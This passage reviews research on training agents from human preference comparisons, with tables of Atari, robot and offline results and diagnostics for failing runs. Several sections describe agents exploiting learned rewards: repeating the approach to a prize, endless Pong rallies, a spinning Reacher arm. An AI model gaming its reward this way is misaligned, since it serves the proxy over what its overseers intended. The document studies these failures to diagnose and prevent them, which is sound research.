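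In 15 of the 57 games, the order of the eight players within the game disagreed with the overall ranking on at least 8 of the 28 pairs. The choice of games can therefore favor one agent over another, especially when there are only seven or nine games. Christiano and colleagues took their seven from the 2013 DQN paper, and Ibarz and colleagues could use only games for which they had demonstrations. Neither set is a random sample of the 57, so the proportion of games in which human comparisons "worked" is not a reliable estimate for Atari as a whole.

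The agents have improved too. Some use a world model, a network trained to predict what will happen next in the game, and practise on its predictions instead of the game itself. According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Through Guided Search* (2024), Dreamer was the first such agent to reach human-level performance on the Atari benchmark by learning inside a separately trained world model. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that its successor, DreamerV3, handles the full Atari benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite and the long tasks of Minecraft. DreamerV3 is also competitive on Atari100K, a version of the benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps of play, or less than two hours.

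A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses a strong modern agent to repeat the online test, in which labellers compare clips while the agent trains. The closest is *OPRIDE* (2026), in which 15 people compared clips from five Atari games, but its agents learned offline from fixed recordings. The 2017 and 2018 scores are therefore still the main evidence on how training on comparisons performs against training on the game score, though their baselines are no longer strong.

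Repeating the test with an agent like DreamerV3 would need some care because its world model learns to predict both the reward and whether the episode will continue. The experimenter would have to train the reward predictor to match the reward model, and retrain it whenever the reward model changed. The continuation predictor would also give the agent a signal that a game is about to end, which the earlier experiments were meant to hide.

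If an agent learned from so little play, people could also judge a much larger share of it. In 2017, they judged about half of one per cent of what the agent did. Two 25-step clips cover 50 steps, so 2,000 comparisons would show labellers every step of a 100,000-step run once. The reward model would then have to predict rewards for far less play that labellers had not seen. But all the labelling would have to fit into less than two hours of game time, unless the run paused for it.

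It is hard to predict how the results would change with a better learner than A2C. The Enduro scores suggest that a better learner can learn from a reward model that looked useless. But a better learner also gets more out of the true reward, so on Seaquest, a learned reward that was good enough to match A2C may be far from good enough to match its successors.

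## How to find out why an agent falls behind

When an agent trained on comparisons scores below its baseline, the natural response is to collect more labels. On Atari that helped in some games and made no difference in others, so it is worth finding the cause first. Ibarz and colleagues list four possibilities:

- the reward model does not fit its labels;
- the agent does not collect the reward that the model offers;
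- some of the labels are wrong;
- the labeller wants something different from the engineered reward.

If an agent falls behind when trained with simulated labels, the problem must be in the reward model or the agent itself, so it makes sense to start with simulated labels and bring in people only once those work.

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model doesn't fit | Compare its loss with the lowest loss that the labels allow | Loss far above that floor |
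| Reward model doesn't fit | Plot learned against true reward over 25 and 1,000 steps | Points scatter instead of forming a line |
| Agent doesn't maximise the learned reward | Have the reward model score a good agent's play as well | The good agent earns more learned reward |
| Wrong labels | Repeat the run with simulated labels, then add random mistakes | Mistakes pull the score down to the level of the human run |
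| Different goal | The same two runs | Mistakes don't account for the gap |

### The loss and its floor

The lowest average loss that ties allow, called the label-entropy floor, is 0.693 times the fraction of answers that are ties. Ibarz and colleagues found losses fairly close to this floor in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The loss was 50% to 100% above the floor in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the floor in Enduro.

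The Enduro agents played well even though their reward model could not predict many of the simulated labeller's choices between nearly identical clips. Such clips often differ by a single point because points in Enduro depend on the car's speed, and the labeller prefers the clip with more points. The reward model did learn the events that matter, such as crashes.

The ratio of loss to floor is a poor guide when games differ this much in their share of ties. A model that has learned nothing and always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693 on every answer. If 80% of the answers are ties, the floor is 0.555 and this useless model is only 25% above it. If 5% are ties, the floor is 0.035 and the same model is at 20 times the floor. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye have a high proportion of ties, so a loss near the floor is weak evidence that their models learned much, while four times the floor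 in Enduro may reflect a good deal of learning. A fairer figure is the share of the possible improvement that the model has made:

(0.693 − loss) / (0.693 − floor).

The allowance for random answers also raises the reward model's lowest possible loss by about 0.05 on each answer that isn't a tie. This makes little difference when most answers are ties, but when only 5% are, it more than doubles the lowest possible average loss.

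Ibarz and colleagues plotted the loss on the training labels. This loss would be low even for a model that had memorised its labels, so the plot should also show the loss on the held-out labels.

### Learned reward against true reward

On a benchmark, the experimenter can also compare the two rewards. Ibarz and colleagues cut the agent's play into stretches of 25 steps, added up the learned and the true reward in each, and plotted one against the other. If the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, all the points lie on a rising straight line. They repeated this with stretches of 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play. The short stretches are as long as the labelled clips, so they test what the reward model learned directly from the labels. The long ones are closer to what the final score measures.

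With simulated labels, the learned reward generally followed the true one, more closely over 1,000 steps than over 25. Over 25 steps in Q\*bert, a model fitted to human labels could not distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but these errors largely averaged out over 1,000 steps. The pattern was similar in Hero. Checking both lengths is useful because a model that is right over long stretches and wrong over short ones has probably learned what is good but not exactly when it happens.

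From these plots, Ibarz and colleagues concluded that the reward model was not the problem in most games. But they made the plots after successful training and, for simulated labels, used the best run. This limits the conclusion, because a reward model can score a good agent's play correctly and still be wrong about all other play. Someone with a failed run should plot that run, along with play from a random policy and from the true-reward baseline.

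### A bad reward or a bad learner?

If the reward model passes these tests, the learning algorithm is the likely cause. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses a more direct test, in which the reward model scores both an agent trained on the learned reward and an agent trained on the true reward. If the agent trained on the true reward scores higher, the algorithm is at fault, because it failed to find behaviour that the reward model rates more highly. If the agent trained on the learned reward scores higher despite playing worse, the algorithm worked and the learned reward is wrong.

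Their Half-Cheetah results contain both failures. The averages are over three seeds, and a program supplied the labels:

| Comparisons | Learned reward: agent trained on it | Learned reward: true-reward agent | True return: agent trained on learned reward | True return: true-reward agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 | 1,101 | 1,627 | 3,447 |
| 7,140 | 684 | 676 | 2,968 | 3,447 |
| 52,326 | 191 | 816 | 1,237 | 3,447 |

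Each reward model has its own scale, so learned rewards are comparable only within a row. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the worse runner higher. With 52,326, it scored the better runner clearly higher, but the agent trained on it never learned to run that way. Someone who looked only at the true return would wrongly conclude that the largest set of labels had produced the worst reward. The agent in that row needs better settings or longer training, and more labels would not help.

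The agent trained on the learned reward and the agent trained on the true reward have to be scored over the same number of steps, because the learned reward's zero point is arbitrary. On a task without an engineered reward, a recording of a competent person doing the task could replace the true-reward agent.

### Wrong labels or a different goal

If simulated labels work but the same number of human labels don't, the experimenter can test whether mistakes are the reason by measuring how often people answer wrongly, then repeating the simulated run with that share of the answers changed at random. When Ibarz and colleagues tried this, mistakes at the rate they saw in people seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge. If the score stays high despite the added mistakes, the labellers probably wanted something other than the engineered reward, and the next step is to check their instructions.

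The test is imperfect because people's mistakes aren't random. They may cluster in clips that are confusing in the same way, and consistent mistakes can distort the reward model more than the same number of random ones.

### When most comparisons are ties

Points are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye that many comparisons end in a tie. Suppose one clip in 50 contains a reward. The chance that at least one of two random clips contains one is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, so only about 270 of 6,800 comparisons carry information about what earns points. The rest train the model to value all ordinary play equally, which it needs to learn but could learn from fewer examples.

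Christiano and colleagues compared clips instead of single frames, and they report that this kept ties from making up a large majority of their labels. Doubling the clip length in the example would raise the share of informative pairs to nearly 8%, but labellers would need more time for each pair, and the reward model would have to spread the credit over more steps. A high share of ties is an early warning, and the share is easy to calculate from the log of answers, even on a task with no engineered reward.

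### Events the labeller never sees

More labels can make up for ties only if some clips contain a reward, which is why extra labels did not help agents without demonstrations in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Poor exploration hurts an agent more when its reward comes from comparisons. An agent trained on the true reward can learn from every lucky success. With a reward model, a labeller first has to see the success in a clip. The 6,800 labels in the 2018 experiment covered at most 0.7% of the agent's steps. If a one-step event happened 100 times during a run and the program picked clips evenly from the whole run, the event would appear in 0.7 comparisons on average, and there would be an even chance that it never appeared.

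The experimenter can find out which problem a run has by searching all of the agent's play for steps that earned true reward. If there are almost none, the agent isn't exploring enough, and the baseline agent trained on the true reward may well be doing badly too. If there are plenty but the labeller saw few of them, the problem is how the program picks clips. Demonstrations help with exploration because they contain successes from the start.

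### Ten against eleven, ten against a hundred

Ibarz and colleagues use an example to explain why reward sizes are hard to learn. In one pair, clip 1 earns 10 points and clip 2 earns 11. In another, clip 1 earns 10 and clip 2 earns 100. A perfect labeller picks clip 2 both times, so the program stores the same weights, 0 and 1, for both pairs, and the reward model cannot learn from them that the second difference is 90 times the first.

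The sizes of rewards matter when an agent has to choose between a small, certain reward and a large one that is uncertain or far away. For example, a one-in-five chance of 100 points is worth 20 points on average, which is better than a certain 10. But if the reward model has learned to value the 100 points at 11, the gamble appears to be worth only 2.2, and the agent will always take the 10.

Comparisons give some information about the size of rewards, because labellers compare the total in each clip. If a clip with one big prize beats a clip with three 10-point targets, the prize must be worth more than 30 points. But a 1.7-second clip has room for only so many targets. If the most it can hold is three, even a perfect labeller's comparisons cannot show whether the prize is worth 40 points or 400. The informative pairs also have to come up by chance.

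A labeller who makes more mistakes on close calls can convey more than a perfect one. Suppose she picks the better clip with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

where d is the difference in points and β measures how sensitive she is to it. With β = 0.05, the two pairs look like this:

| Pair | Difference d | Perfect labeller picks the better clip | This labeller picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 11 | 1 | 100% | 51.2% |
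| 10 against 100 | 90 | 100% | 98.9% |

Solving the formula for d gives d = ln(P / (1 − P)) / β. Her error rates then give differences of 1 and 90. Without knowing β, we can still recover their ratio, 90 to 1. The perfect labeller's 100% gives an infinite d for both pairs, so it shows only which clip in each pair is better. Mistakes that don't depend on the difference don't help either. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time and is otherwise perfect picks the better clip 95% of the time for both pairs.

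*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a labeller's answers determine the reward of every possible step if she follows the formula exactly and answers without limit about clips of every length. In some environments, though, unlimited answers from a labeller who never makes a mistake determine little more than the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. Similarly, *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that some kinds of irrational behaviour revealed more about a person's reward than perfectly rational behaviour did, if the program had the right model of the irrationality.

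Careful labellers are still better, because with the number of labels that people can supply, the harm from wrong answers probably outweighs the information they give about the size of a difference. Even after 1,600 answers about the 10-against-11 pair, the typical sampling error is 1.25 percentage points, as large as the effect itself. Real people also don't follow the formula exactly. When Tien and colleagues replaced a perfect simulated labeller with one that did follow it, the trained agents got much worse, although the new labeller gave the wrong answer to fewer than 3% of the pairs in one set of runs.

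### A worked case: the submarine that never surfaces

In every version of the 2018 experiment, the Seaquest agent failed to learn to come up for air. Ibarz and colleagues give two reasons. First, the agent could not see the game end, and the small penalty that replaced the ending was smaller than the reward it gained from extra shooting time. Second, the comparisons did not show how much more it is worth to bring a full load of divers to the surface than to shoot enemies.

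A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the two faults combine. Suppose shooting earns 0.1 per step under the learned reward. With a discount of 0.99, an endless supply of this is worth 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. The submarine is on its last life and almost out of air, and surfacing takes 40 steps without any shooting. These are the agent's options:

| Situation | Surface | Stay down and die |
|---|---|---|
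| Death ends the episode | 0.99⁴⁰ × 10 = 6.7 | 0 |
| Hidden ending, penalty of 2 | 6.7 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Hidden ending, divers' bonus of 10 after 20 steps | 6.7 + 8.2 = 14.9 | 8 |
| Hidden ending, bonus learned as 1 | 6.7 + 0.8 = 7.5 | 8 |

In Seaquest, if death ended the episode, the agent would surface for air to protect its future rewards. When the episode's end is hidden, the game restarts with a full oxygen tank and the agent resumes shooting at once, so dying is the quickest way to get air. The bonus for rescuing divers would be enough to make the agent surface, but not if the reward model has learned only a tenth of its value.

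Giving the simulated labeller a larger penalty for the game ending would leave most labels the same. A clip in which the game ends already loses to most other clips, so making the penalty ten times as large would change a label only where that clip used to win or tie.

Human labellers would have fixed only part of this problem. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that running out of air was very bad and picking up divers was good, but did not mention bringing the divers to the surface.

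The case is hard to fit under one of the four causes because hiding the ending changed the task itself. One test is to train an agent on the true reward with the ending still hidden. If the agent surfaces, the learned reward caused the failure. If it doesn't, the modified task is enough to explain it. The true reward should not be clipped in this test. The 2017 baseline trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so it too may have undervalued the divers' bonus, which could be one reason agents trained on comparisons came so close to the baseline.

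### Agents that exploit the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while labels were still coming in. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward climbed. The rise in predicted reward shows that the learning algorithm was working.

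Ibarz and colleagues connect this to imprecisely timed rewards. Because a comparison spreads credit evenly over a clip, the steps just before a prize also gain some reward. This does little harm in ordinary play, where the agent approaches the prize and then takes it, so the total over 1,000 steps is still about right. But if an agent finds a way to repeat the approach without taking the prize, it can collect the misplaced reward indefinitely.

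The same thing can happen on a simple robot task. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained SAC agents on simulated comparisons in Half-Cheetah, then froze the reward models and trained new agents on them. They varied the original agents' training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. The original agents performed better when they trained longer, but the new agents trained on their reward models performed worse. Each setting had ten reward models and five new agents per model, so this is unlikely to be luck.

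McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that when an agent trains for longer between labels, most of the labelled clips show it running well. The reward model is then trained on few comparisons between bad and middling movement, which is what a beginner needs guidance on. In their account, the first agent was unaffected because it had passed through that stage earlier. The distribution of their clips fits this hypothesis. The result also counts against the idea that learned rewards are better shaped than engineered ones, at least for an agent that starts from scratch.

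In a small grid world with two rooms, averaging five reward models prevented the failure. New agents trained on the averaged reward all did at least as well as the original agents. With a single model, nearly as many new agents did substantially worse than the originals as did substantially better. A single network sometimes gives a high reward to a place that no clip showed, and averaging makes such errors smaller. The original agents did equally well with one model or five. Averaging may therefore be worth the extra computation when someone plans to reuse a reward model, even though it did little for Atari agents trained alongside their reward models.

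### Labels collected only at the start

The endless rallies in Pong have a different cause. They appeared when Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels before training. The labeled clips showed an agent that moved at random, so they included many lost points and hardly any won ones.

A reward model fitted to these comparisons learns that missing is bad but learns little about scoring. Suppose it gives −1 for a miss and 0 for everything else. An endless rally then earns 0, the most any policy can get. Winning every point also earns 0, so training does not favor it over rallying.

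### Why continued labelling repairs this

If labelling continues during training, the new labels correct an agent that exploits the reward model. As the exploit takes up more of the agent's play, clips of it reach the labeller, who ranks them below clips of proper play. The reward model then predicts less reward for the exploit, and the agent stops using it. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but the exploitation lasted only when the reward model was frozen.

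How quickly new comparisons close a loophole depends on the labelling schedule. The full schedule starts at roughly 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps and falls to about 5 by the end of the run, so a loophole that the agent finds late lasts longer. People also labelled in batches, about once every six hours, and between batches the agent played 1.2 million steps (22 hours of Atari) without new labels.

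The labeller also needs something to compare the exploit with. If the agent does nothing else, both clips show the exploit, and the answer cannot teach the reward model that proper play is better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) avoids this by pairing the current agent's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, which doesn't have to be especially good. The method starts from a flawed engineered reward and uses the comparisons to learn a correction that is added to it. When the flawed reward ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Someone running the standard method can do something similar with little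 extra work by keeping some clips from an earlier, better-behaved policy and pairing them with new ones.

### Accurate on the test set, useless for training

The usual check on a reward model is how often it predicts the labeller's choice on pairs it has not seen. Tien and colleagues show that a good result on this check can mean little. They trained expert agents on Reacher and on two assistive tasks, in which a robot feeds a person or scratches an itch on their arm. They then varied how often the experts acted at random, from never to always, to produce 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. A program compared the true rewards of every pair, which gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained new agents on it for a million steps, with three seeds each.

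In each cell with two numbers, the agent trained on the learned reward comes first and the true-reward agent second:

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned reward | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

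The reward models predicted nearly all the choices correctly, yet each one scored the failing agent higher than the expert. More comparisons did not reliably help. In Reacher, the true return was −13.3 with 780 comparisons, −11.9 with 7,140 and −42.7 with 52,326.

Tien and colleagues attribute the failure to causal confusion, in which the model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't cause the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the same problem "reward confusion". In the Reacher data, joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the model gave a small bonus for speed. That bonus hardly affected any comparison in the test set, but it became enormous when the new agent folded its arm and spun at speeds far outside the data.

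In almost every recording of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped a great deal in Reacher but not in feeding, where the distance itself was misleading. Missing inputs can be just as harmful. When the reward model could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4% because the robot spilled the food and then brought the spoon to the mouth. An agent trained on the true reward with the same missing inputs still succeeded 99% of the time.

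These results show a cause that is missing from the list of four. The labels were correct and expressed the engineered reward, the model fitted them, and the agent maximised the model, but the model did not generalise from the labelled behaviour to the behaviour the agent discovered later. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) studies agents that learn when a person steps in to correct them, and it accounts for this cause explicitly. It bounds the gap between the agent and the human using the quality of the labels, the error in optimisation, and the difference between the states the agent visits and those in the labelled data.

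It is less clear how well continued labelling corrects causal confusion. Tien and colleagues tried it in a preliminary experiment, adding comparisons with ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, and the agents still did badly. Yet in 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained Reacher agents with 700 comparisons collected during training, and these did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Any of several differences between the set-ups might explain the contrast, and nobody has tested them separately. The 2017 labellers compared short clips instead of whole trajectories, and the reward model learned alongside the agent from the beginning, whereas Tien and colleagues tried to correct a model that had already learned the wrong rule from a large data set.

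Penalising the agent for leaving the labelled data did not work either. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell labelled steps from the agent's own and subtracted a penalty based on its output, but the agent learned to exploit the penalty too, and performance got worse. The classifier is more useful as a diagnostic. In the feeding task, the measured distance between the two sets of steps was 4.7 when the reward model's inputs included everything relevant and 45.7 when they left out the food. If a classifier can easily tell an agent's play from the labelled clips, the reward model's test accuracy applies to behaviour the agent no longer produces.

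## Human labels against simulated labels

Most of the results so far come from simulated labellers, and human labels are usually somewhat less effective. On the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, 700 human labels worked as well as 350 to 700 simulated ones. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Someone planning a human experiment from simulated results could therefore start by multiplying the number of labels by 1.7 to 2. This is only a rule of thumb, because each human learning curve behind it comes from a single run, and it fails in games where labellers teach something other than the score.

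Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels were less effective than simulated ones on Atari: mistakes, disagreement between contractors who label the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling. The pace matters because the agent keeps changing. If a contractor gives 300 answers in one sitting, they all concern roughly the same stage of play, and the reward model gets little guidance on the next stage. A simulated labeller answers immediately and keeps to the schedule. Better scheduling of contractors, such as shorter and more frequent sessions, could close this part of the gap.

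### When people's judgement helps

The four-legged Ant learned better from human labels than from simulated ones, apparently because contractors favoured clips in which it stood upright. If the robot was not upright in either clip, they were told to choose the one in which the centre of its body was higher, so they could reward an Ant for getting halfway up. A fixed bonus for being upright does not reward this partial progress, which may be why the bonus in the engineered reward was less useful.

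In Enduro, human labellers gave the A2C agent credit for closing in on other cars. This raised its performance above its baseline, to about the level that DQN reaches when trained on the game score. DQN agents later learned the game from simulated labels alone, so the human labellers seem to have made up for A2C's poor exploration, and a learner that explores better needs that help less.

BeamRider was the only game in the 2018 experiment where human labels beat simulated ones, and Ibarz and colleagues think this was probably due to implicit shaping by the labellers. They don't say what the shaping consisted of, but the labellers may have disliked seeing the player's ship destroyed. In 2017, labellers were told that getting shot was "very bad", while the simulated labeller counted only points and a penalty at the end of the game. Enemies in BeamRider come to the player, so an agent that stays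 alive gets many chances to score.

### When it harms

The same dislike of dying made the agent passive in Montezuma's Revenge, where it has to take risks to make progress. Simulated labels worked in this game, but human labels did not.

Pong and Breakout had a different problem. Labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more learned reward by letting the ball drop and taking an easy hit after the restart. Clip length probably contributed, because a 1.7-second clip of Pong often contains a hit but seldom a point, which leaves labellers little else to judge by if they don't want to keep answering "tie". The 2017 instructions for Breakout also listed hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks. Extra human labels improved the Pong score significantly, although the smallest simulated schedule had been enough.

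The 2017 agent with human labels got stuck on the first level of Q\*bert. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to evaluate. The 2018 agents did not have this trouble with clips of the same length, but they also had demonstrations, and confusing clips may do less harm when an agent has another source of information.

Ibarz and colleagues found that their annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Human labels might be expected to help most in games that are hard to explore, because people can encourage a promising direction before the agent scores any points.

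A made-up example shows how such a pit can form. Suppose a labeller prefers a clip of the character walking towards a key to a clip of him standing still, but rates walking away and standing still as equal. The reward model could then give +1 for approaching and 0 for retreating. An agent could pace back and forth and earn +1 on every lap without touching the key. If retreating earned -1 instead, each lap would add up to 0.

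Ng, Harada and Russell proved a general version of this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Extra reward is sure to leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the environment, only if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any measure of progress, s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. The agent then pays back on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. Labellers who compare short clips have no reason to keep such accounts. Ibarz and colleagues found demonstrations a more consistent guide to exploration.

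### Ordinary mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that 5% to 10% of the labels in their human experiments were wrong, or 340 to 680 of the 6,800 labels in a full schedule. Errors at those rates seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge, where few comparisons are informative and each wrong label therefore matters more.

The reward model's allowance for 10% random answers looks a little small next to this, because half of random answers are right by chance, so it covers only a 5% error rate. A labeller who is wrong 10% of the time would need an allowance of 20%. Ibarz and colleagues do not explain how they counted mistakes. If they used the game score as the standard, some of the labels they counted as mistakes may have been deliberate choices by people pursuing a different goal.

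*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel, 2021), from the group behind PEBBLE, builds human failings into the simulated labeller. Its basic formula gives the probability of preferring clip 1 as

P = exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r₁ₜ) / (exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r₁ₜ) + exp(β Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r₂ₜ)),

where H is the clip length, r₁ₜ and r₂ₜ are the true rewards at step t of each clip, β is the labeller's sensitivity to differences, and γ here controls how much the early steps count. Changing the formula or adding a rule to it produces five kinds of imperfect labeller:

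| Labeller | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Errs more often when the clips are close (finite β) |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability |
| Skipping | Refuses a pair if neither clip earns enough |
| Tying | Answers "tie" if the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip (γ below 1) |

With γ = 0.9, the first step of a 25-step clip counts 8% as much as the last. Flipping one answer in ten substantially lowered performance on the robot tasks, both for PEBBLE and for the older method rebuilt on PPO. This result is worse than the one on Atari. PEBBLE stops collecting labels early in training, so later answers cannot offset the wrong ones, which may account for some of the difference.

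These labellers make it easy to test whether a method tolerates careless labelling. All five still base their labels on the engineered reward, so none of them would have produced the agent that drops the ball in Breakout or the one that closes in on cars in Enduro. A method that passes every B-Pref test can still fail with people whose goal differs from that reward.

### A hundred crowd workers

The largest set of human labels for these benchmarks comes from Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, who paid about 100 crowd workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. The agents learned offline, from fixed recordings. On Atari, workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips per game, and the researchers trained agents with CQL on rewards from three sources. These are average scores over three seeds, with standard deviations:

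| Game | True reward | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

The average is higher with crowd labels than with simulated ones in all five games. But in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the gap is a small fraction of the spread between seeds, so those three games give no reason to prefer either kind of label. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that crowd labels consistently outperformed simulated ones, perhaps because people notice details that the score leaves out.

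That leaves Breakout and Q\*bert. A Welch t-test estimates that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 15% of the time for Q\*bert, so that lead could easily be luck, and about 4% of the time for Breakout. With five games to test, though, the chance that at least one reaches 4% by luck is about 18%. The Breakout gap is probably still real, because the score from human labels (33.5) is eleven times the score from simulated labels (3.0), but the simulated labels may explain it more than the crowd does. Ibarz and colleagues' agents scored 40 to 100 in Breakout from simulated labels, so a score of 3 suggests that something went wrong in the simulated-label runs.

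The table also lacks a baseline trained with a constant reward, which would show how much the labels contributed. Yuan and colleagues avoided the expert recordings because an agent can do well on those by imitation alone, but this may also be true, to a lesser degree, of the medium-quality recordings they used. In Pong, both learned rewards led to higher scores than the true reward, and in Enduro all three scores are within eight points of each other.

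### The same crowd on robot tasks

For the D4RL recordings, Yuan and colleagues used three offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and two kinds of reward model. The plain network adds up a reward for each step, as in 2017. The transformer's reward for a step can depend on what came before, and it gives some steps more weight than others. Scores are on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100:

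| Algorithm and tasks | True reward | Simulated, plain | Crowd, plain | Simulated, transformer | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, MuJoCo robots | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| IQL, Ant in a maze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| IQL, robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| CQL, MuJoCo robots | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL, Ant in a maze | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
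| CQL, robot hand | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC, MuJoCo robots | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| TD3BC, Ant in a maze | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| TD3BC, robot hand | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Crowd labels scored higher than simulated labels in seven of the 18 comparisons, one of nine with the plain network and six of nine with the transformer. Crowd labels were roughly as good as simulated labels here, which is all that Yuan and colleagues claim for most of these tasks. The choice of reward model often made a bigger difference than the choice of labeller. On one set of Walker recordings, TD3BC using crowd labels scored 26.3 with the plain network and 84.1 with the transformer.

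Some of the baselines need checking. CQL scored 2.1 on the robot hand with the true reward and about 42 with every learned one, which suggests the true-reward baseline failed. In the detailed results, three of TD3BC's true-reward scores are identical to IQL's, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error. TD3BC's printed average doesn't match those scores, so it may have been calculated from the correct ones.

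Crowd labels showed their clearest advantage outside these benchmarks, in a simulated driving task where the car had to turn left across a junction. IQL succeeded in 70% of attempts with crowd labels, 52% with simulated labels and 53% with the true reward, each ±3 points. The engineered reward combined bonuses for progress with penalties for collisions, lane changes and lost time, using hand-set weights. As with the Ant, human labels did best where the engineered reward was an awkward statement of the goal.

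### Why 2018 and 2024 disagree

In Breakout and Pong, human labels did clearly worse than simulated ones in 2018, but in 2024 they did far better in one game and about equally well in the other. Label quality is one likely reason. Yuan and colleagues gave their workers five examples with an expert's analysis and discarded labels from anyone who did badly on a small set that experts had already labelled. In a trial on the left-turn task, workers who were given the examples and passed the filter agreed with the experts 98% of the time. This kind of filtering removes careless answers and people who have settled on the wrong goal, such as hitting the ball for its own sake.

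Offline training also makes a flawed reward less dangerous. The 2018 agent could discover by experiment that dropping the ball led to an easy hit, but an agent trained with a pessimistic algorithm such as CQL is unlikely to adopt that trick unless some recordings show it. Yuan and colleagues also did not test Montezuma's Revenge, where human labels failed most clearly. Neither experiment is conclusive, since the 2018 plots of the human reward models rest on one run per game and the 2024 averages on three. The 2018 failures are still the better guide to the risks of training an agent online.

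### Ten labels from people

A smaller human test from 2026 compares the two kinds of label when there are very few of them. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces VOTP, a method that starts from ten labelled pairs and spreads their labels to thousands of similar ones. The human labels for the robot-arm tasks came from four people without a robotics background, and those for Hopper and Walker from an earlier study. The last column adds IQL's score with a reward of zero everywhere, from a separate experiment on the same recordings:

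| Recordings | Simulated labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 | 53.6 |
| Walker, medium replay | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 | 100.7 |
| Door Open | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 | 59.6 |
| Drawer Open | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 | 61.0 |
| Plate Slide | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 11.3 | 38.4 |
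| Sweep Into | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 11.3 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

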